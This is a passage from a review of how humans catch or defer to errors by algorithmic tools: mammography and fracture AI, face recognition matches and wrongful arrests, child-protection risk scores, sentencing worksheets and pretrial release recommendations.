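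Taib and colleagues advise vendors to concentrate on reducing misses, because readers may dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more. Both are hard to do with an existing model, because lowering its threshold to catch more cancers also produces more marks. Bernstein's radiologists also accepted most false flags. In two of their three AI sessions, the flag was only the word "abnormal", whereas the NHS readers always had a location and a score to check. The NHS readers had little experience with AI, and their habits may change as they get used to it.

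### Fractures and missing denominators

Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, studied children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones fragile. Seven radiologists looked for fractures in 336 X-ray images, first unaided and then, at least eight weeks later, with an AI that drew boxes around suspected fractures. In 76 instances, at least five of the seven were right and the AI was wrong. Of these, 52 were AI misses and 24 were false alarms.

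The majority of radiologists was right in 76 instances where the AI was wrong, 52 of them misses and 24 false alarms. These instances come from the unaided round, when the radiologists had not yet seen the AI's output and so could not have been correcting it. They show only which of the AI's errors were easy for radiologists working alone. The difference between the two types of error is also smaller in proportion than in raw counts, because the AI made more misses (80) than false alarms (62). The majority was right about 65% of the misses and 39% of the false alarms.

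The paper also records how each radiologist's answers changed between rounds, which comes closer to measuring scrutiny. The table shows changes for the worse, averaged across the seven radiologists.

| What the AI did | Number | Changes for the worse, per radiologist | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a real fracture | 80 | 16.3 real fractures dropped | 20% |
| Marked a real fracture | 126 | 8.7 real fractures dropped | 7% |
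| Marked a fracture that wasn't there | 62 | 1.6 false fractures added | 3% |
| Correctly marked nothing | 140 | 3.1 false fractures added | 2% |

Radiologists are not perfectly consistent, and they sometimes changed a right answer to a wrong one even when the AI was right. They dropped 7% of the real fractures that the AI had marked, but 20% of those it had missed. By contrast, they added false fractures about as often when the AI had drawn a false box as when it had correctly drawn none. This second comparison is approximate, because false positives in the two rounds did not have to be in the same place. Still, the AI's missed fractures seem to have misled these radiologists much more than its false boxes did.

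Trusting the AI when it drew no box also helped the radiologists a lot. Working alone, they tended to see too many fractures, perhaps because missing one in these children seemed especially serious. With the AI, each radiologist dropped an average of 19 false fractures that it had not boxed, as well as the 16 real ones. Their accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, even though the AI's own accuracy was only 74.8%. A hospital that told its radiologists to ignore the absence of a box might therefore lose more than it gained.

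### Second readers and arbitration panels

Many breast-screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested what happens when AI does the first reading and the second reader can see its marks. Four radiologists did second readings of mammograms from 220 women, giving 1,760 double readings, counting each breast separately. The first reader was either the AI or one of five other radiologists. A computer randomly assigned the cases and randomly chose whether to reveal who the first reader was. The AI's marks looked the same as the radiologists' marks.

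| First reader's decision | Readings | Overturned by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flag | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Right flag | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Wrong clearance | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Right clearance | 998 | 55 (6%) |

These figures combine human and AI first readers. The second readers were exercising judgment, since they overturned wrong decisions far more often than right ones and cut the number of errors from 446 to 301. Calculated separately, d′ is 1.7 for flags and 1.3 for clearances, and c is about 0.9 for both. The second readers therefore needed about equally strong evidence to overturn either kind of decision, but were somewhat better at recognising wrong flags, perhaps because a mark gave them a specific spot to examine. With only 52 wrong clearances, chance could easily produce the gap between 49% and 38%.

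The researchers then compared the AI with human first readers. After allowing for whether the first reader had been right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. They interpret this as closer scrutiny of the AI and say the difference came mainly from correcting its false positives. But the AI's false positives may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcifications, but 21% of those on harmless masses.

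The random disclosure is better evidence that radiologists treat an AI's readings differently. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of all the AI's readings when they knew it had read first, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. Before the study, they had spent half an hour learning about the AI's performance and common mistakes, which may have encouraged them to question it.

Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had flagged but none that a colleague had flagged. Six of the 13 dismissals happened when the first reader's identity was hidden, so knowing that the mark came from a machine doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the tumours were subtle, that the AI's boxes fitted them badly, or that its many false alarms had worn readers down. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a human did (85.0%), mainly because the AI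 raised more false flags. One author works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI and so has an interest in showing that radiologists can correct its false flags.

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD examined real screening decisions on 54,991 women. Radiologists held a consensus discussion about women flagged by either of two radiologists or by the AI. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone and only 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

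Some of that difference is expected, because radiologists who recall only the most convincing 4.6% of cases should find cancer in a larger share of them. Counting cancers per flag avoids this problem. For every 1,000 women flagged by the AI alone, radiologists recalled 46 after discussion and found cancer in about ten. For every 1,000 flagged by one radiologist alone, they recalled 142 and found cancer in about five. The radiologists seem to have required stronger evidence to recall a woman flagged by the AI than one flagged by a colleague. The trial could not yet show how many cancers they missed by dismissing the AI's flags, because women who were not recalled had no further tests.

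Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) could count such cancers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* because they used old mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. They replaced the second human reader with Google's AI for 45,602 women at two London screening centres. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated, making the final decision when the first two readings disagreed and, at one centre, whenever either reader had recalled the woman. Many of the researchers work for Google.

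Arbitration removed about 73% of the false recalls. It also overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The programme found 13 of these cancers at the original screening, while 28 were found between screenings and 52 at the next round. Before arbitration, the AI and the first human reader together recalled 32% of the women whose cancers appeared between screenings, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%, so it removed most of the AI's advantage in finding these cancers early.

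Some of the overruled recalls were right only by luck. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who found nothing suspicious at that mark had judged it correctly. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the readers still rejected the mark. The readers also had earlier mammograms for three-quarters of the 93 women, and often said that these had changed their decision.

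The arrangement gives readers much less chance to catch the AI's misses. If the AI and the first reader both clear a scan, it never reaches arbitration. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the Swedish MASAI trial goes further, giving about 90% of scans to a single reader with AI.

### Experience and reasonable trust

Less experienced radiologists tend to follow wrong AI advice more often. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

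Experience may protect readers better against an AI's false flags than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. When the AI falsely flagged an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the AI. Taib's experienced NHS readers also handled false marks well, but they failed to catch many of the cancers that the AI had missed.

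*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of error directly, but its results are inconclusive. Twenty trainee radiologists read written descriptions of invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Among the ten junior trainees, falsely low estimates cut correct decisions on malignant cases from 92% to 48%, and falsely high ones cut correct decisions on benign cases from 76% to 48%. Senior trainees resisted both. Each percentage comes from only 25 answers, and there was no significant difference between types of case. With a real scan, a falsely low estimate might also stop a radiologist from searching for a tumour, but here the written descriptions already told trainees what was in the image.

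Following a wrong output doesn't prove that someone trusts the AI too much. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave chest X-rays to 227 professional radiologists, with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. The predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists moved towards the AI's answer, but less than its accuracy justified. They also treated its prediction and their own impression as independent evidence, although both came from the same image. For example, a harmless shadow that looks like disease to a radiologist might also cause the AI to predict disease, and the radiologist would then treat the match as stronger confirmation than it was. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain.

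Radiologists can therefore give an AI too little weight overall and still follow many of its mistakes. Bernstein's labels were right 87% of the time, so a radiologist who was unsure about an X-ray had good reason to go along with them. Experiments that look only at the AI's errors measure the harm of going along with it when unsure, but not the benefits.

One possible remedy is to show the AI's output only when its confidence is high, as McLaughlin and Spiess propose for judges. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. On cases where the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 63% without its output, 53% with it and 62% when the system withheld uncertain outputs. But withholding them also led clinicians to miss more true cases, perhaps because they took the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong.

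### How jurors judge a missed finding

Michael Bernstein later led a test of whether radiologists are right to fear a record of disagreement with the AI. More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI, reports that 50.0% of these mock jurors held the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, compared with 72.9% when the AI had flagged it. Its figures for lung cancer were 63.5% and 78.7%. Bernstein told Brown University, in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), that missing something the AI found could leave radiologists worse off than missing it with no AI.

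If blame of this kind pushes radiologists to accept flags, it might save some patients like those with the 13 cancers that the second readers dismissed, but it would also leave more false positives uncorrected. Jurors might also blame a radiologist who followed a false flag and ordered a harmful biopsy, but the experiment didn't test this because the radiologist had missed a disease in every story.

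Earlier research on treatment decisions found similar results. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient then came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, write that US evidence shows lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. They note that in some countries court-appointed experts decide these questions instead.

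Telling people how often the AI is wrong can reduce the blame they place on the radiologist. When Bernstein's team told participants that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A radiologist in breast screening could often cite a much higher rate of false flags. In the AI arm of Warren's study, about 92% of the women recalled by either reader before arbitration had no cancer during follow-up.

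In a follow-up experiment reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors faulted a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. When the radiologist had read the scan twice, 53% did. Reading twice takes longer, and it may do more to protect the radiologist from blame than to protect the patient from errors. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing wrong AI advice still changed a correct answer to match it in 33.9% of cases, close to the 36.1% rate of following the advice when they saw it first.

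## People checking face recognition matches

Someone checking a face recognition match may have only two photographs to compare, whereas a radiologist who doubts an AI's mark on an image can call the patient back for more tests. In a police search, the software has already selected one of the two photographs.

### How the software proposes a match

Face recognition software converts each photograph into a list of numbers describing the face and calculates how similar two lists are. It then compares this similarity score with a threshold chosen to keep false matches at an acceptable level, as Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) explain in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. A false match (a false positive) occurs when photographs of two different people score above the threshold, and a false non-match (a false negative) occurs when two photographs of the same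 person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

A passport gate compares a traveller with one photograph, but a police search compares a picture of an unknown suspect with everyone in a database and returns the most similar faces as candidates, all of which are wrong if the suspect isn't in the database. Even if the software falsely matched only one in a million pairs of different people, searching ten million photographs would produce about ten false candidates, the closest lookalikes among ten million people.

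An officer can reject a wrong candidate. But if the suspect's photograph is in the database and scores too low to be returned as a candidate, the officer never sees it and cannot correct the false non-match, however carefully they work.

Choosing from a list of candidates is also difficult. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces they had to find and more than 60% of the children's faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students.

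### How many false matches people catch

Edakoth and colleagues measured how well people recognise false matches when they don't know what the software concluded. They ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would falsely match one in 1,000 pairs of different people, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These marked out three bands of similarity. The researchers took three of the highest-scoring pairs from each band, leaving out twins, and added three pairs of photographs of the same person.

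Each of 801 untrained volunteers rated the 12 pairs for one algorithm on a scale from "absolutely certain" that the people were different to "absolutely certain" that they were the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different". Converting their published d′ and c values back into percentages gives the share of false matches that volunteers caught.

| How often the algorithm would falsely match two people this similar | All | A | B | C | D |
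|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 94% | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 90% | 89% | 89% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 79% | 84% | 76% | 71% | 83% |

Edakoth and colleagues found that the share of false matches missed by volunteers more than doubled at the strictest setting, from 8.5% to 21%. In their discussion, however, they write that detection rates "dropped by more than half".

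Volunteers caught a smaller share of the false matches in the strictest band because the people in those pairs looked more alike. A strict threshold removes false matches between people who look only roughly alike and leaves the near doubles, who are also hard for a human to tell apart. This limits the benefit of having two people confirm a match, as the AI Act requires for some systems, because a near double may well fool both.

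A strict threshold still leaves fewer false matches after review. Among ten million comparisons of different people, a threshold that falsely matches one pair in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false matches, and reviewers with these catch rates would miss nearly 900. A threshold of one in 100,000 would produce 100, and they would miss about 20. An agency therefore shouldn't loosen its threshold just to make its reviewers look more effective. But it also shouldn't assume that reviewers who catch nine in ten false matches at a loose threshold will catch the same share at a strict one.

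The researchers also report that c fell from 0.46 in the loosest band to 0.18 in the strictest, and take this to mean that volunteers became less inclined to answer "different". But the volunteers saw the pairs in random order and did not know which band each came from. A simpler explanation is that they kept the same cutoff throughout. Because c is measured from the midpoint between the two kinds of pair, it falls when the two faces in different-person pairs look more alike, even if the cutoff stays the same.

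By the usual measures, the four algorithms were about equally accurate, with false non-match rates at or below 1% at every setting. But in the strictest band, volunteers missed 29% of algorithm C's false matches and only about 17% of A's and D's. Edakoth and colleagues recommend that agencies consider how well people can catch an algorithm's errors before choosing it. That advice is sensible, but the ranking of these four algorithms is uncertain. Each contributed only three false matches to each band, so even with 200 people judging them, a different three might change the ranking.

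Volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. These were the true matches with the lowest scores, and nine of every 12 pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged volunteers to answer "different". Still, such errors matter a great deal when most matches are right. If 990 of 1,000 matches were right, a reviewer who did as well as these volunteers did in the strictest band would remove eight of the ten false matches but also about 330 true ones.

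The photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, unlike many surveillance images. Trained examiners would probably do better than these volunteers. No volunteer saw the software's result, so the experiment measures how well people spot false matches and can't show how often they would defer to the software.

### When reviewers see the verdict

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether people defer to verdicts shown with the photographs. Their 376 volunteers judged 12 pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person. One group saw no verdict. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels contained no useful information.

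| Wrong label | Correct answers without a label | Correct answers despite the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" (false match) | 81% | 75% |
| "Different people" (false non-match) | 70% | 66% |

Volunteers caught 75% of the false matches and 66% of the false non-matches. People who saw no labels also did better on pairs showing different people, so the labels didn't cause this gap. The wrong labels reduced correct answers by similar amounts, six and four percentage points. They had no clear effect on d′ but shifted c, which suggests that volunteers still saw the differences between the faces but needed less resemblance to answer "same" when a pair was labelled "same". Labels from a computer and from a human had almost identical effects.

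People might defer more to a system they know to be accurate. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) asked participants to judge 84 pairs of faces alone and then 84 more with a simulated system. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right on 97.6% of pairs. The real algorithm behind the simulation had made no errors on these faces, so the researchers introduced some by reversing its decisions on the pairs closest to its threshold.

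The experiment gives no good reason to think that people defer more to one kind of error. Compared with participants' unaided judgments of the same pairs, accuracy fell by 15 points when the verdict was wrongly "same" and by five when it was wrongly "different". But people in a control group, who had no help at any point, also became more willing to answer "same" as the session went on. After subtracting the changes in the control group, the falls were 12 and ten points, and each figure is based on only two face pairs.

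Participants also seemed unable to tell when to trust the system. After the same adjustment, a "same" verdict made them about 12 points more likely to answer "same", whether the verdict was right or wrong. They scored 75% alone and 83% with the system's help, but they would have scored 98% by copying every verdict. In a later experiment, Carragher and Hancock made the system err on pairs that at least about nine in ten people had judged correctly alone, and accuracy on those pairs still fell.

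People fail to correct the software partly because they tend to find the same faces difficult. Carragher and Hancock compared the algorithm's similarity scores with how often people judged each pair correctly. For photographs of the same person, the correlation was 0.56, so people often failed to recognise the pairs that the algorithm scored as least similar. For photographs of different people, the correlation was weaker, at −0.27. Reviewers may therefore be better able to catch false matches than false non-matches, even when they see both.

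As in Pesapane's mammography experiment, asking people to answer before they saw the system's verdict did not stop them from deferring to it. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and judged whether they showed the same person. They then saw the verdict of a system that was right 92.3% of the time and answered again. When the verdict was wrong, the number of correct answers fell by 31% to 45%, depending on how long participants had seen the faces. They switched to the wrong verdict on 33% of the pairs where their first answer was a guess, and on 7% of those where they had felt certain. The photographs had disappeared by then, so participants could not look again, although a reviewer usually could. The published figures combine false matches and false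 non-matches.

How people check matches also depends on how accurate they think the software is. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) showed 94 participants the output of one real algorithm but described it as 95% accurate in one part of the task and 70% accurate in another. When participants were told 70%, they caught more of the algorithm's errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. Compared with when they were told 95%, their odds of answering correctly were about 1.4 times as high when the algorithm was wrong and about 17% lower when it was right.

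These experiments mostly used equal numbers of same-person and different-person pairs, whereas hardly anyone at a border carries someone else's passport. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people without software missed 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Border officers may therefore miss more false matches than people did in the laboratory.

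The rarity of impostors also affects how officers treat a non-match. Carragher and Hancock cite a European border standard that allows automated gates to reject up to 5% of genuine travellers. If 100,000 travellers included ten impostors, a gate at that limit would wrongly reject about 5,000 people. Even if it also stopped all ten impostors, more than 99% of its non-matches would be wrong. Howard and colleagues warn that officers may get into the habit of explaining away such results. Officers with this habit would correct nearly all the false non-matches but also let through impostors whom the software had stopped.

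### Wrongful arrests after a face match

US police forces often treat a face match as a lead that officers must investigate before making an arrest. In several wrongful arrests, officers allegedly skipped that investigation. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. According to his complaint, the police department's policy did not allow officers to identify a suspect from a face match alone.

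In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. The judge ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and that the detective does not, at this stage, have the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. The court has not yet decided whether Osorio's allegations are true. If other courts follow this reasoning, police officers will have a personal reason to question matches, whereas the mock-juror experiments suggest radiologists are safer accepting the AI's flags.

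A Tennessee woman's legal complaint similarly alleges that police in Fargo, North Dakota, treated a face recognition match as probable cause, the level of evidence they need for an arrest, without corroborating it (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

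In Florida, police arrested Robert Dillon after software matched him to a suspect in grainy surveillance images from Jacksonville Beach. The AI Incident Database records that he reportedly spent a night in jail, lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never visited the city. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) criticises officers for treating candidate matches as probable cause.

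In such cases, looking more carefully at the photographs might not have helped, because the software selects people who resemble the suspect. Officers needed evidence that didn't depend on the face, such as where the person was at the time of the crime. That kind of evidence ended Osorio's prosecution, but only after he had been jailed.

Counts of these arrests vary. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented cases by March 2026. When Dillon sued in June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at more than a dozen in recent years, and Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* called him the fifteenth person arrested this way. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) notes that police have only limited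 duties to disclose their use of the technology, which is partly why the true number is unknown.

Even a complete count of wrongful arrests would not be enough to calculate the share of false matches that officers catch. When an officer rejects a false match, there is no arrest and no lawsuit, so case reports include only the false matches that officers missed. Fifteen wrongful arrests would mean that officers caught 85% of false matches if there had been 100 of them, and 99.85% if there had been 10,000.

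Case reports also contain no information about offenders whom the software failed to identify. After three misidentifications and a legal settlement in 2024, Detroit police run 91% fewer face searches than in 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Fewer searches should mean fewer false matches, but some of the searches police no longer run might have identified the right person. A police force could estimate how often its software misses people by searching for suspects whose identity it has already confirmed by other means.

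## Overrides in court and child-protection records

Courts and child-protection agencies have recorded many thousands of decisions that people made with a risk score or recommendation in front of them. These records show when someone departed from the recommendation, but seldom whether the recommendation was wrong. Two useful exceptions are Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault changed some of the risk scores that child-protection workers saw, and Maryland, where clerical mistakes changed some of the sentences recommended to judges. Researchers later worked out what the scores and recommendations should have been, so they know which were too high or too low.

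### Wrong risk scores at a child-protection hotline

When someone phones Allegheny County's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. From August 2016, workers also saw a score from 1 to 20, based on public records, that estimated how likely the children were to be removed from their home or reported again. If the removal risk reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker who wanted to close the case needed a supervisor's approval.

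The county later discovered that its database had been returning zeros for some information it held, so the tool had calculated some scores from incomplete family histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the score on the worker's screen with a recalculated one for 11,802 calls. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high.

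Workers investigated calls with similar displayed scores at different rates depending on whether the score was correct, so they were not simply following the screen. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. They responded much less to scores that were too high. The top band was the only one in which they clearly investigated overestimated cases less often than correctly scored ones.

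The "mandatory" label is a flag, so it allows a rough comparison of how often workers caught each kind of error. Workers declined to investigate 43% of the calls labelled by mistake (false positives), compared with 34% of all labelled calls, so they had some ability to tell wrong labels from right ones. They investigated about 71% of the calls that should have had the label, and this rate was roughly the same whether the displayed score was high or low. They therefore seem to have caught about 71% of the false negatives.

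Some of that difference comes from how workers already treated risky calls. Before the county introduced the tool, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have received the label. The false positives are also less clearly mistakes than the name suggests. Most scoring errors were small, so many of the wrongly labelled families probably should have scored just below the cutoff, and a careful worker might have investigated them without the label.

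The need for a supervisor's approval does not explain why workers left overestimates alone, because it applied only to high scores, where they corrected overestimates most clearly. Fear of blame for closing the wrong case is a more plausible explanation, but De-Arteaga and colleagues did not measure this fear.

The workers were also well placed to notice a score that was too low, because they had heard the call and could open the family records that the tool had misread. In Skitka's flight simulator, by contrast, students who stopped watching the gauges had nothing else to alert them to an unannounced event. Allegheny's workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never made these decisions without a score, would do as well.

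There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. First, the recalculated score is only what the tool would have produced with the right inputs, so a worker who "corrected" a score may have agreed with the repaired tool but still been wrong about the child. Some evidence suggests the workers were right. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county went on to provide services in more than half of the underestimated cases, compared with 15% of the others. Second, nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the calls that workers closed.

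The researchers also recalculated the scores later, when the records may have changed. An investigation can reveal, for example, that a different adult was responsible for the abuse. If the new information raised the recalculated score, the original score would look too low partly because the county had investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected scores less than the false zeros did, but the changes could still exaggerate how well workers spotted underestimates.

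### Mistakes on Maryland sentencing worksheets

Maryland judges receive a worksheet with a recommended sentencing range. A lawyer or probation agent completes it by scoring the crime and the offender's record, then looking up the range in a grid. People filled in these worksheets by hand, so the errors were human. The study can therefore show how judges treat an official recommendation, but not whether they would treat a computer's the same way.

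In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) checked 17,052 worksheets for men aged 18 to 35 sentenced on a single charge. About a tenth contained a mistake, usually because someone had copied the wrong range from the grid. Of these mistakes, 55% were too high and 45% were too low.

The researchers then estimated how much the sentence changed with each additional month in the recommendation. A month added by mistake would have no effect if the judge ignored or corrected mistakes, and as much effect as a correct month if the judge trusted the worksheet completely.

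| Type of crime | Each correct month | Each month added by mistake | Each month left out by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 12 days longer | about 6 days longer | about 6 days shorter |
| Violence | 21.5 days longer | 12.6 days longer | 21.7 days shorter |
| Property | 13 days longer | no clear effect | no clear effect |

For violent crimes, judges followed recommendations that were too low as closely as correct ones, but when recommendations were too high, they gave the extra months about 40% less weight. A worksheet recommendation that was a year too high therefore added about five months to a violent offender's sentence, while one that was a year too low took off more than eight. The difference is statistically significant.

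This is the opposite of what happened in Allegheny County, where workers were better at correcting scores that were too low. A preference for leniency may explain part of the difference. Almost half of Maryland sentences were below the recommended minimum, and a judge who already thinks the guidelines are too severe has little reason to question a low number. Judges could also easily go below a high one, because they did not have to justify a departure in writing and no higher court reviewed it.

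Leniency can't be the whole explanation, because the same courts treated the two kinds of mistake alike in drug cases. Bushway and colleagues attribute the difference to experience. A Maryland court handled an average of 297 similar drug cases a year but only 13 similar violent ones, and the grid for violent crimes was more complicated, so judges would have had a weaker sense of the normal sentence for a violent crime. Property cases fit this explanation, because many of the judges had handled large numbers of them in lower courts and barely responded to mistakes in either direction. Unfamiliarity explains why judges relied on the worksheet in violent cases, and a preference for shorter sentences could explain why they relied on it more when it was too low.

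The asymmetry disappears in violent cases that ended in a plea bargain, where the defendant admits guilt in return for a concession. Bushway and colleagues suggest that judges look less closely at these cases. But that alone should have given both kinds of mistake more influence, and mistakes that were too low had less. Another possibility is that prosecutors, rather than judges, correct the low numbers. They bargain over the sentence before the judge sees the case and may have a reason to challenge a number that is too low.

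### Release recommendations in New York City

Most records contain only the recommendation and the decision, with no accident of this kind. The largest set comes from New York City, where a tool estimates how likely defendants are to return to court if a judge releases them before trial. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. In 88% of them, the tool recommended release on recognizance, where the defendant promises to return and faces no bail or other conditions.

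| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges followed that recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |

In violent-felony cases, judges overrode 70% of the tool's release recommendations. They set bail or ordered detention in 41% of these cases and chose something less severe in the other 29%. In nonviolent-felony cases, judges in the Bronx were 1.8 times as likely to follow a release recommendation as judges in Manhattan or Staten Island.

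A release recommendation is the absence of a flag, but a judge can override one without thinking it a false negative. The tool predicts only whether the defendant will come back to court, and a judge who expects the defendant to return may still override the recommendation for fear of another assault. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. Because the judge's decision reflects aims that the prediction leaves out, researchers can't treat it as a rival prediction.

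Even a judge who cares only about whether defendants appear in court could override many correct recommendations. Researchers can't count how many of a judge's overrides caught an error, because they can observe whether a defendant appears only if the defendant was released (the "selective labels" problem).

Most of the overrides in violent-felony cases probably did not catch errors. Suppose that 14% of the defendants recommended for release would have missed court or been arrested again, which is roughly the rate in another large US city that used a similar tool. Even if judges had identified all of them, they would account for only a fifth of the overrides. The rate among New Yorkers charged with violent felonies may be different, but it would have to be 70% for every override to have caught an error.

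### Whether the overrides were accurate

Researchers can work around the missing outcomes by comparing judges who often override with judges who seldom do. If overrides of release recommendations catch dangerous defendants, fewer people who appear before the stricter judges should go on to offend.

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that about 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. Judges who followed them at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. If the two groups of judges saw similar defendants, the stricter judges' extra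 detentions do not seem to have improved safety.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined the accuracy of overrides more directly in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. The tool predicts the same two risks, so omitted payoffs are less of a problem than in New York. The judges also usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes.

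| Recommendation | Share of cases | Share that judges overrode | Approximate number of overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | 16% | 54% | 3,300 |
| Release | 84% | 12% | 3,800 |

The judges were more than four times as likely to reject a "detain" recommendation as a "release" one. But they detained more people against the tool's advice than they released against it, because the tool recommended release much more often. These judges would look lenient from the override rates alone, but slightly harsh from the counts alone.

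To measure accuracy, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, if a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers asked how many would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Without this step, a judge who was merely stricter than the algorithm could seem more accurate, because stricter judges release fewer people who could miss court or be arrested.

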